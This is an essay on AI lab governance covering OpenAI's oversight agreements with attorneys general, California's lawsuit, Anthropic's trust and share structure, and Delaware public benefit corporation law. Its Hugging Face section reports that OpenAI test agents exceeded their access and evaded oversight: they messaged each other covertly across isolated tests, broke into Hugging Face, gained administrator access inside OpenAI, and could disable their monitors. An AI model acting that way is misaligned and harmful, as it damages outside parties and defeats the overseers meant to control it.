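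One open grade soon changed. On 9 September the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board but not the company's, about six weeks before the deadline for a second such director. The *OpenAI Report Card* calls the timing a public-relations move during an uproar over safety. Perhaps it was, but the clause still worked. OpenAI had put both of the directors it added in July on both boards, and a commitment with a specific number and date got it to appoint one to the nonprofit's board alone.

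### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI announced those two directors on 21 July, the same day it admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They copied some of Hugging Face's private code and also gained administrator access to systems inside OpenAI. The table below shows who found out what, according to Not For Private Gain.

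| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in separate tests begin leaving messages for each other | A team at OpenAI, which did not see why it mattered |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders trace suspicious activity to a test and advise that stopping it "was not required" | The responders |
| 4 July | Agents crash an internal server, and OpenAI's repair happens to erase their messages | OpenAI staff |
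| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | OpenAI staff |
| A weekend in July | Agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which reports it to law enforcement |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | The public |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups publish their own investigation | Everyone |

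OpenAI's staff had at least three chances to stop the problem before it involved Hugging Face. They saw parts of it in May, June and July, but the company did not connect them. Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the FBI heard about the attack before OpenAI noticed it.

The safety committee is not in the table because nobody has disclosed when it learned of any of this. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards. If Kolter heard about the server crash on 4 July and let the tests resume, the committee made a serious mistake. If he did not hear, his right to see whatever the company's directors see was of little use, because they probably had not heard either.

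The agreement was also poorly suited to this incident. The committee's best-known power is to halt the release of a model, and these models were still in testing. Its general authority covers "model development and deployment", so it could probably have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. But part-time members who meet to review finished models would struggle to notice problems during a training run.

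### From a letter to a lawsuit

The first attorneys general to respond had no agreement with OpenAI. On 3 August Brenna Bird of Iowa announced a letter to the company from a coalition of 15 states (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Forkast reports that the states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, including those on unreleased models, and warned of sanctions if it did not. California and Delaware are not on Forkast's list of the states involved. Alabama went further on 24 August and issued a subpoena, citing the company's "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

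On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would slow its training while it improved its safeguards, and ten days later it restarted its largest training run. California's investigation became public about a week after that. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026) reported that a subpoena followed. OpenAI therefore decided for itself when it was safe to resume, before California's attorney general, the official with the most authority over its nonprofit, had announced an investigation.

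California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 118 days after the company's disclosure. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed, while assuring the public that it had the models under control. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is alarming but hard to interpret, because "lost control" could cover both a break-in at another company and an agent that briefly opened a web page it shouldn't have.

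The complaint also describes how little a subpoena can produce. Bonta says OpenAI handed over little beyond material that was already public and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders, and that it refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, calls this an accusation of stonewalling. If the accusation is accurate, neither the regular meetings nor the duty to provide "timely information" got Bonta what he wanted when it mattered most. But his investigators did obtain the figure of 80, which is more than the public had.

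OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Models from Anthropic and Meta did also break into other organisations' systems, but the auditors at Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's incident as arguably the most serious, partly because so many agents worked together.

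Bonta also quotes OpenAI's own research against it, including an October finding that its agents could disable the systems meant to monitor them. This is good evidence, and he is right to use it. But other labs may conclude that if they publish bad news about their models, it will be used against them.

In early December the suit was less than three weeks old, and the court had not yet ruled on any of it. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) describes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety".

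### Why did Bonta not sue over the mission?

The complaint rests on two laws that apply to any business in California, although that phrase sounds like an accusation that OpenAI betrayed its charter. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or misleading business practices. The other is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers or disturbs a whole community. Californian cities and counties have used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from old houses. Neither law is about charities, and Bonta's introduction doesn't mention the Charter or the restructuring agreements.

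There are good practical reasons for this choice. To win a claim based on the mission, Bonta would have to prove that the directors made safety decisions for the sake of profit, and he would need records that OpenAI has not given him. A nuisance claim requires him to show that the tests endangered the public, and the attack on Hugging Face is strong evidence of that. Misleading statements are easier still to prove, because OpenAI published its assurances about safe testing and Bonta can compare them with what happened. A suit over the agreements could also raise awkward questions about what his office had learned in a year of meetings.

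The remedies also differ. Bonta wants a judge to order safer practices, impose penalties and take away the profits from the risky conduct. *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (Katz, 2026) also describes court-ordered changes as a central aim. If granted, these remedies could improve safety by making OpenAI test its models more carefully. The suit would not strengthen the nonprofit's control, replace directors who failed to supervise the company, or make OpenAI stop competing with anyone.

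The size of any penalty depends on how the judge counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 for each one. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, a trivial sum for a company its size. Courts sometimes count each misled customer instead, which could make the penalty enormous for ChatGPT. Bonta has also named the nonprofit as a defendant. If the court made the nonprofit pay, the money would come out of the charitable assets he is supposed to protect.

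The choice to sue for public nuisance is encouraging for other AI projects. Anthropic has no nonprofit above it, so no attorney general could supervise it through an agreement like OpenAI's, but California could already bring a nuisance case against it. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes Bonta's version of the rule: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards". This rule applies to a lab whether or not it has a charter.

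The outcome is less encouraging for charters. Nine months after the agreements, OpenAI had its worst known safety failure in the area where they put the mission above profit. Attorney General Bonta, who negotiated them, then sued under other laws. No court has yet decided whether OpenAI's mission-only duty has any practical effect. Bonta can still sue to enforce that duty, but the longer he goes without enforcing the agreement, the easier it will be for OpenAI to treat it as a formality.

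### What holds an attorney general back?

Voters elect the attorney general in both California and Delaware, and both offices were up for election on 3 November 2026, thirteen days before Bonta sued. Elections can make an attorney general more willing to act, as they apparently did with Fisher. They also make the agreement less secure, because a future attorney general who saw it as an obstacle to growth could end it without asking a court, as long as OpenAI's nonprofit also agreed in writing. People outside the United States, who make up most of the humanity in OpenAI's mission, have no vote in these elections.

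Attorneys general from both parties have put pressure on OpenAI so far. Bonta and Jennings are Democrats, while Republicans led the August letter and issued Alabama's subpoena. At least eight other states were already suing the company over harm to ChatGPT's users, according to Boone. With so many attorneys general involved, OpenAI can't rely on one friendly official, though only Bonta and Jennings have authority over its nonprofit.

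The shortage of money and expertise is harder to fix. The complaint lists eight lawyers under Bonta's name, and the company they are suing raised $122 billion in a single funding round. Those lawyers also handle consumer fraud and data breaches. Jennings's account of her review mentions outside lawyers and a financial adviser but no one who understands AI models. That was reasonable for a review of who should own what, but to judge whether a training run is safe to restart, her office would need people whom OpenAI and its rivals are trying to hire.

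California also wants OpenAI to stay. The agreement's preamble credits the company with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy, and OpenAI's first commitment is to keep its headquarters there. Bonta's announcement of the deal, the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), lists that promise alongside safety among the concessions he obtained, though it has little to do with a mission to benefit humanity. California's interest in keeping the company lets OpenAI threaten to move to Texas if the regulator demands too much. Delaware has a similar weakness, since much of its revenue comes from companies that incorporate there and could leave. The November suit suggests that this interest doesn't stop California from acting against a company that has embarrassed it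 in public, but it may matter more in a private meeting about a breach that nobody else has noticed.

Finally, the federal government may take away the states' power to regulate AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Barmann notes that a broad federal AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, was still before Congress when Bonta sued. Depending on its final wording, the bill could plausibly forbid states to regulate how companies develop and test models. A nuisance suit that asks a judge to change OpenAI's testing would then be vulnerable. A claim that the nonprofit's directors neglected their duties would be harder to prove than the claims Bonta brought, but it would be safer from such a law because states have long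 supervised charities and that role isn't specific to AI.

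## Can trustees who choose the directors hold a company to its mission?

Instead of putting a nonprofit in control of Anthropic, its founders gave a group of outsiders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trust has seats for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds this power through a single Class T share, which pays nothing and carries no vote on ordinary shareholder business.

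Directors tend to please whoever can replace them. In most companies that means shareholders, who mainly want profit. Most of Anthropic's directors answer instead to trustees who own no shares in the company. In 2023 Anthropic described the trust as "a different kind of stockholder" and did not expect it to interfere in everyday business. The trustees are there for rare and extreme cases, such as making sure that managers check a future model for catastrophic risks instead of rushing it to market.

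### How does one share control a board?

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised Anthropic on the trust as outside lawyers, explain its design in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. By the autumn of 2026, it could fill four of the board's seven seats.

The trustees can't give orders to the directors they elect, who have the same balancing duty as the rest of the board. If the trustees dislike a decision, they can argue with those directors or replace them with people who might decide differently. The trustees have no direct power over the chief executive, whom only the board can dismiss.

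Anthropic must warn the trust before it takes certain steps that could change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees can't veto either, so they would have to use the warning to persuade their directors to vote no, or to elect ones who would. This is similar to the 21 days' notice that OpenAI's nonprofit owes California, except that the attorney general would then go to a judge and the trustees would go to the board. But the most dangerous decisions may not look like changes to the company, because starting a risky training run or continuing to race a careful rival is ordinary business for an AI lab.

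The trustees can also request any information or resources "reasonably appropriate" to the trust's purpose. As written, this right is better than anything the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI. Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when a request would take unreasonable effort that clearly exceeds its benefit to the trust. Morley and colleagues present these as examples, so there may be other grounds for refusing.

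The first ground seems narrow. The second is more worrying, because it is hard to prove that an investigation will be worth the effort before doing it. Trustees also have to know what to ask for. OpenAI's own staff missed the importance of the messages its agents left each other, and an outside trustee would have been unlikely to request them. Anthropic has helped with this problem under its safety policy by sending the trustees reports on a new model's abilities and safeguards before its release, though the company writes those reports.

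### Who may sue the trustees?

Suppose the trustees become lazy, elect the chief executive's friends to the board and never ask for a document. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries could take them to court. But the LTBT is a purpose trust, which serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so it needs an enforcer, a person or group with authority to take the trustees to court.

Delaware's statute on purpose trusts allows a trust agreement to name who can enforce it. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's agreement names the company itself and groups of stockholders who have held enough of its stock for long enough. The public, which the trust is supposed to protect, therefore cannot sue the trustees, although the company and stockholders it is supposed to restrain can.

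Shareholders would find it hard to sue the trustees for caring too much about safety, because an enforcer has to show that the trustees departed from the trust's purpose, and the mission is part of that purpose. But the trustees must also make sure that Anthropic combines its pursuit of profit with its mission, so a shareholder could argue that trustees who shut down a profitable product had neglected part of their duty. A court might well reject this argument, but the trustees would still have to spend months answering it.

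I would be wrong to call the other danger a lawsuit, since it is the lack of one.

If the trustees grew too friendly with Anthropic's managers, the company would have no reason to complain, and neither would most of its shareholders. A few long-standing investors who care about the mission might sue if together they owned enough shares, but nobody other than the company and its shareholders could. If the founders had set up a charitable trust, Delaware's attorney general could have enforced it for the public, but a trust whose purpose includes shareholders' profits would probably not count as charitable. Some offshore jurisdictions deal with the problem by requiring an independent enforcer.

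### Could the shareholders simply overrule the trust?

The 2023 design allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree to change them. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change them without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last route a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and the required supermajority increased as the trust's power grew.

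The failsafe alarmed Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety commitments. Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) argued that nobody could judge the trust without knowing how large a supermajority the failsafe required. Amazon and Google owned a lot of Anthropic, so a few investors might have been able to reach the threshold easily. Investors might not need to use the failsafe, because trustees who knew that investors could abolish their powers would avoid provoking them. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, and Stein-Perlman suspected that the details would make the company look bad.

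Several readers replied that "powerless" was too strong. One compared the trust to an American president, who has a lot of power even though Congress can override a veto with two-thirds of each house. This reader argued that the trust would be powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for instance by a simple majority vote, and that Anthropic's description ruled this out. Another reader suggested that Anthropic might be hiding the trust's strength from nervous investors rather than its weakness from critics.

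The figures that later emerged somewhat support the defenders. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a machine-generated summary of an earlier certificate, gives the threshold as 75% of the voting power until November 2025, with an alternative route through majorities of the founders' and preferred investors' shares, and 85% after that. At 85%, shareholders with just over 15% of the votes could have protected the trust even if all the others voted against it. But Stein-Perlman's point about intimidation still holds, because the possibility of a vote can frighten trustees even if they never lose one.

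### What changed when Anthropic went public?

On 20 November 2026 Anthropic completed its initial public offering, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each for about $94 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It also reorganised its stock into five classes. The table combines the description of these classes in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed three days earlier, with details from *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

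| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on "certain limited matters" | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
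| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

The founders gained the most. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 847 million shares are about 5% of the company, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. But their Class F share outvotes everyone else on general business, including the election of every director the trust does not choose. If most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split the same way as the Class A votes. It disappears once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

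The trust therefore elects four of the directors and, in practice, the founders elect the other three. Just before the listing, according to loops, the three directors not elected by the trust were the chief executive, Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Novartis head Vas Narasimhan and, apparently, former White House official Chris Liddell. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps, a software executive, resigned in May.

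With that seat empty, the trust had elected three of the six directors, and the certificate in force that October let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. If the board had split according to who elected each director, he would have won. The trustees had the legal power to prevent this at any time by electing a fourth director, but after about five months they had not done so.

The trust also had a vacancy among its own trustees. They elect their successors for one-year terms, after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive, and few have stayed long. According to Stein-Perlman, the first two to leave were Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation and left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest, and Paul Christiano, who left in April 2024 for a government post. Christiano now sits on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced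 the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, but Lichtenberg's list of trustees that October does not include him. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, was still a trustee.

The other three trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October. All three have secure reputations and don't need Anthropic's approval, which is good for their independence. But unlike Christiano, none of them made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". If the trustees have to judge whether a training run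 is safe, they will probably depend on experts Anthropic employs or pays.

### Who can overrule the trustees now?

Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created Class E, stock that pays nothing and carries a vote on only a few matters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor, so the vote would belong to people who still have a stake in the company's work.

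Earlier that month, loops had found nothing in the certificate then in force that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several other classes. But loops presumed that the trust agreement, which was still secret, contained another way to dissolve the trust. Anthropic then created the new classes and filed the trust agreement with its prospectus, so Mowshowitz had more information than loops. It also amended the prospectus at least three times before the sale, and the terms may have changed again. Most likely, the founders and employees can overrule the trustees together, but neither group can do so alone.

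If so, the listing has largely removed the danger Stein-Perlman worried about in 2024. Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares, and public investors can't outvote the founders. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, describes the structure as insulation from investor pressure. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so they have less reason than most shareholders to put profit first.

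But greed is only one reason to break a charter. The founders of an AGI project might believe that the world is safer if they win the race, and their employees might agree. Trustees are most useful when everyone inside is sure of being right, but Anthropic seems to have given insiders the power to overrule its trustees. If investors had that power instead, they would at least have different motives from the managers.

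Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL reports that once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups, elected one at a time to three-year terms. This would slow a hostile takeover, but it could also weaken the trust, because Delaware's default rule lets shareholders remove directors from such a board only for cause, such as misconduct. Unless Anthropic's certificate makes an exception for Class T, the trustees would lose the power to dismiss a director merely for neglecting safety, at the point when Mowshowitz expects them to be running the company.

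The trust is meant to make Anthropic's board more independent, but it has already had the rather strange effect of letting an executive help select candidates for the board. Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, though she can't choose the trust's directors.

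### How OpenAI's board lost in five days

The power to appoint and dismiss can prove weaker than it looks when someone uses it. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day.

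The directors had a very strong legal position. The nonprofit controlled the company, investors had no vote on the nonprofit's board, and no outsider could remove its members. No court ordered the directors to reverse their decision, but by the following Tuesday night they had agreed to bring Altman back, and of the four only D'Angelo kept a seat.

The staff could withhold their work. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Many of them believed in Altman, but they also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

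Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave believable. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them, so the staff could leave together and continue the same research. OpenAI also depended on Microsoft that weekend much more than the reverse, because Microsoft supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Nadella said publicly that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

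The directors could deny Altman his job, but they had no other source of computing power and no way to make researchers stay. Their most drastic option was to let the company collapse. A board whose duty is to humanity could in principle accept that, and Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that it might be consistent with the mission. But the researchers would have moved to Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority, and the race to build AGI would have continued without the board.

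It is unclear how much this proves about charters. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety. The directors never told the staff that Altman had broken a particular promise in the Charter. If they had published evidence of a broken promise, some of those 700 people might have hesitated.

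One of Stein-Perlman's readers thought the dismissal could easily have succeeded under slightly different conditions, and noted that prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50% during those days. Another replied that the markets showed only how little traders knew about the board's position. The second reader is right about the markets, but the first still has a point, because a more careful board could have avoided surprising the company's main supplier and employees and then refusing to explain itself.

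### Would Anthropic's trustees do any better?

The trustees would need a majority of the board to dismiss Dario Amodei. With the trust's fourth seat empty, its three directors could only tie with the other three. Amodei could not use his casting vote in a decision about his own job, but a tied motion would still fail. The trustees would need to elect a fourth director who agreed with them, and all four would have to vote for dismissal.

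Anthropic's staff could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. Losing their Class E shares would hardly deter them, since those shares have no monetary value. And if Mowshowitz is right, they might not have to leave, because they and the founders could together overrule the trustees by a vote. Anthropic's governance rules would then formally provide a power that OpenAI's employees had to improvise over a weekend. The trustees could win such a dispute only by dividing the founders from the employees, and for that they would need convincing evidence of a breach.

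Anthropic depends on several suppliers instead of one, so no single company could do to the trust what Microsoft did to OpenAI's board. But the suppliers' contracts also put pressure on the directors. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that Broadcom has agreed to lend up to $42 billion to cover the rent on chips. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion on hand. A director who voted for a long pause in training or sales would have to explain how the company would pay those bills.

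Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. Trustees who wanted to slow that work would be opposing the company's central business plan. The directors they chose would hear, perhaps correctly, that slowing down would hand the lead to a less careful company. OpenAI's board faced the same difficulty when the company's researchers were about to join Microsoft.

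The trustees do have some advantages. None of them works for the company, so they are less exposed to the pressure that made Sutskever change sides. They also have remedies short of dismissing the chief executive, such as replacing a single director, and no other shareholder votes on that seat. Hundreds of employees would be unlikely to threaten to resign over the departure of a part-time director they had never met.

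There is no public record of the trust removing anyone. One director, Kreps, resigned, and loops assumes the reason was a conflict of interest. The trust has therefore shown that it can appoint directors, but not that it can discipline them. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), expects the real test to come when the public benefit starts to cost the company money. The trustees would be wise to use their power over a smaller matter before then. If they removed one director for ignoring a specific safety commitment and published their reasons, they would learn how the founders and employees react while there was still time to respond.

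## Can shareholders enforce a public benefit purpose?

If Anthropic's trustees fail to act, its shareholders may still be able to. Delaware law lets some shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) sue directors who neglect the public benefit, and the same law applies to OpenAI.

In an ordinary Delaware company, directors may look after customers or the public only as a way of eventually making shareholders richer. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter instead requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. The section sets no weights, so directors are balancing whether they give the public a tenth of the weight or nine tenths.

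The public cannot sue directors over how they weigh the public benefit. Under section 365, a director owes no duty to people merely because they have an interest in that benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. A family harmed by a chatbot can sue the company for the injury, but it can't sue the directors for giving safety too little weight.

Even when shareholders sue, a safe harbor protects directors. It treats a director's duty to balance as satisfied if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose Anthropic's directors sincerely believe that humanity is safest if Anthropic wins the race to AGI. If they have read the relevant reports and have no conflict of interest, the safe harbor probably protects them even if they are wrong. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist, told Ortutay that people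 in Silicon Valley "echo chambers" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

Under section 365, a director's stock ownership does not by itself create a conflict of interest in a balancing decision, unless it would create one at an ordinary company. This weakens an argument a plaintiff might make, that these directors are not disinterested because many hold very valuable stakes in the company. Dario Amodei's roughly 240 million shares, for example, were worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

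### How much stock does a plaintiff need?

Under Section 367, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need only the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of stock. At a listed company worth more than $100 million, $2 million is therefore enough.

Anthropic's listing therefore made a large difference. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 16.9 billion. Two percent of that is 339 million shares, worth about $28 billion at the offer price of $83. At that price, $2 million buys only about 24,100 shares, or about one in every 700,000.

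| Company | Value of 2% | Smallest holding that qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, listed | About $28 billion | $2 million |
| OpenAI, unlisted, at its $852 billion valuation | About $17 billion | About $17 billion |
| A listed PBC worth $60 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

The $28 billion figure is slightly too low if Lichtenberg's 5% leaves out the new shares in the offering. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) reports roughly 956 million new shares and a company value of $1.5 trillion, which would make 2% worth about $30 billion. The $2 million threshold stays the same.

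Before the listing, even a co-founder with 240 million shares would have needed another shareholder to reach the 2% required to sue. Now a thousand people with $2,000 of stock each could sue together. An employee who has kept $2 million in ordinary shares could also sue alone, which matters because employees often learn of a breach first. OpenAI is still unlisted, so only its largest investors qualify. Its nonprofit holds far more than 2%, but most of the nonprofit's directors would have to approve a suit against a board on which they also sit.

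Anthropic's trust probably can't use section 367 because its single share, which it cannot sell, is neither 2% of the company nor worth $2 million.

When shareholders sue over a board's decisions, they usually do so on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. To bring one, they must generally have owned stock when the breach happened, so someone who buys Anthropic stock after reading about a reckless training run generally can't sue over that run. Shareholders must also either ask the board to bring the claim itself or explain why the directors could not judge that request impartially.

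Open Casebook points out that Delaware sets no minimum holding for derivative suits at ordinary companies, unlike suits to enforce the purpose of a public benefit corporation (PBC). The minimum keeps people from buying one share just to harass a PBC, but it also means that a shareholder needs more stock to enforce a public purpose than to sue over an ordinary company's management.

### What can shareholders find out?

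A PBC must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives, picks the standards for measuring progress and assesses its own success. A company may promise more, such as a public report or third-party certification, but the statute does not require it. A lab could probably comply with a report full of true and favourable facts.

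A shareholder who suspects a breach can demand the company's records under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law. The shareholder doesn't have to meet the 2% threshold but does need a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. According to the law firm Cooley (2025), Delaware's courts had steadily expanded what shareholders could obtain, from board minutes to emails. In March 2025 the state's legislature reversed much of that. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) describes the new definition of "books and records" as a list of formal documents, such as minutes and board papers, that leaves out informal email.

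Mondaq explains that a shareholder who wants more records must now show a "compelling need" by "clear and convincing evidence". Cooley wondered whether this exception would undo the rule in practice. A shareholder who already has a leaked email might meet the standard, but one who only suspects that such an email exists will struggle.

This is a serious problem for an AI project, because the early signs of a breach are likely to be in engineers' messages and test logs. Nobody has disclosed whether any OpenAI director heard about the warnings that staff saw before the Hugging Face attack. If the board minutes from those weeks don't mention the warnings, that would still help a plaintiff, because it would suggest that the directors were not informed. But the plaintiff would first need to know that the warnings existed.

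### The first case was about money

For 13 years, no Delaware court ruled on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that there was no direct case law until July 2026. Simmerman advised Anthropic on its trust, but other lawyers describe the lack of case law in the same way.

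The company in that case, MPower Financing, lends money to international students. In January 2025 it urgently needed cash to satisfy its lenders. Two investment funds that had already lent it about $109 million offered $20 million more if they could convert their old loans into stock. They would pay $2.25 a share, compared with the $15.50 investors paid in 2021, and their stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. MPower's board gave the decision to a committee of three independent directors. Owners of more than half the stock objected in writing and asked for a shareholder vote, but the committee approved the deal without one.

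Shareholders with nearly 30% of the stock sued in August 2025. They relied on the *Revlon* rule, which requires directors who sell control of an ordinary company to seek the best price they reasonably can. In *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management* (Cook, 2026), Nathan Cook, a judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, held that PBC directors have no such duty, because they must also weigh other interests. He dismissed the case before trial, and the plaintiffs may not file it again.

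The shareholders lost because their complaint did not allege that the committee had ignored students or MPower's mission. They objected that the committee had not looked hard enough for a better deal, which concerned only their own money. When they later argued that the committee had done no balancing at all, Cook replied that they could not add a claim in a brief and that they could have demanded MPower's records before suing.

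This helps a board that wants to put safety first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Elon Musk's very high offer because they distrusted him. After *Drakes Landing*, Anthropic's directors could turn down a similar offer from a buyer they thought reckless. But the safe harbor also protects directors who accept such an offer, if they have considered the public's interests and decided that the money matters more.

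### How could a mission-minded shareholder win?

Suppose a rival is about to overtake Anthropic, so its board approves a training run that the company's safety staff think is too dangerous. A shareholder who is considering a suit demands the minutes. If they record a long discussion of the risks to the public, the suit would almost certainly fail. But if the board discussed only revenue, the shareholder can plead that the directors never informed themselves about the other interests they had to balance.

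Even that might not be enough. Cook wrote that plaintiffs must plead a failure to become informed about "the three interests" that directors have to balance. Read literally, this requires a failure on all three, so a shareholder who showed that the board had studied profits carefully and ignored humanity would lose. That would be absurd, and Cooley (2026) seems not to expect it, since it warns boards that a record covering only finances leaves them exposed. Cooley also advises companies to define their public benefit precisely. Anthropic's benefit, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term good, is so broad that almost any decision could plausibly serve it.

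A shareholder could instead argue that the decision was irrational, but Cook treated this as a question of waste, which Delaware courts almost never find. For a decision to count as waste, the company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave". A dangerous training run that produces a valuable model does not meet that standard.

Cook left open a slightly better option for shareholders when control of a company is sold. A court might ask whether the directors' balancing of interests fell outside the range of reasonableness, a test he called "PBC enhanced scrutiny". The test could help a shareholder challenge the sale of a lab to a careless buyer. It probably wouldn't apply to the decision to train or release a model, because that is ordinary business.

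### What could the judge order?

Shareholders are unlikely to win damages. Delaware lets companies excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and MPower had done so. Such a clause does not cover bad faith or disloyalty, but under section 365 a failure to balance counts as neither for this purpose unless the director had a conflict of interest or the company's certificate provides otherwise. Cook also noted that when the safe harbor applies, it defeats claims against outsiders accused of helping with the breach. An investor that pressed a lab's board to neglect its public benefit purpose would therefore be protected whenever the safe harbor protected the board.

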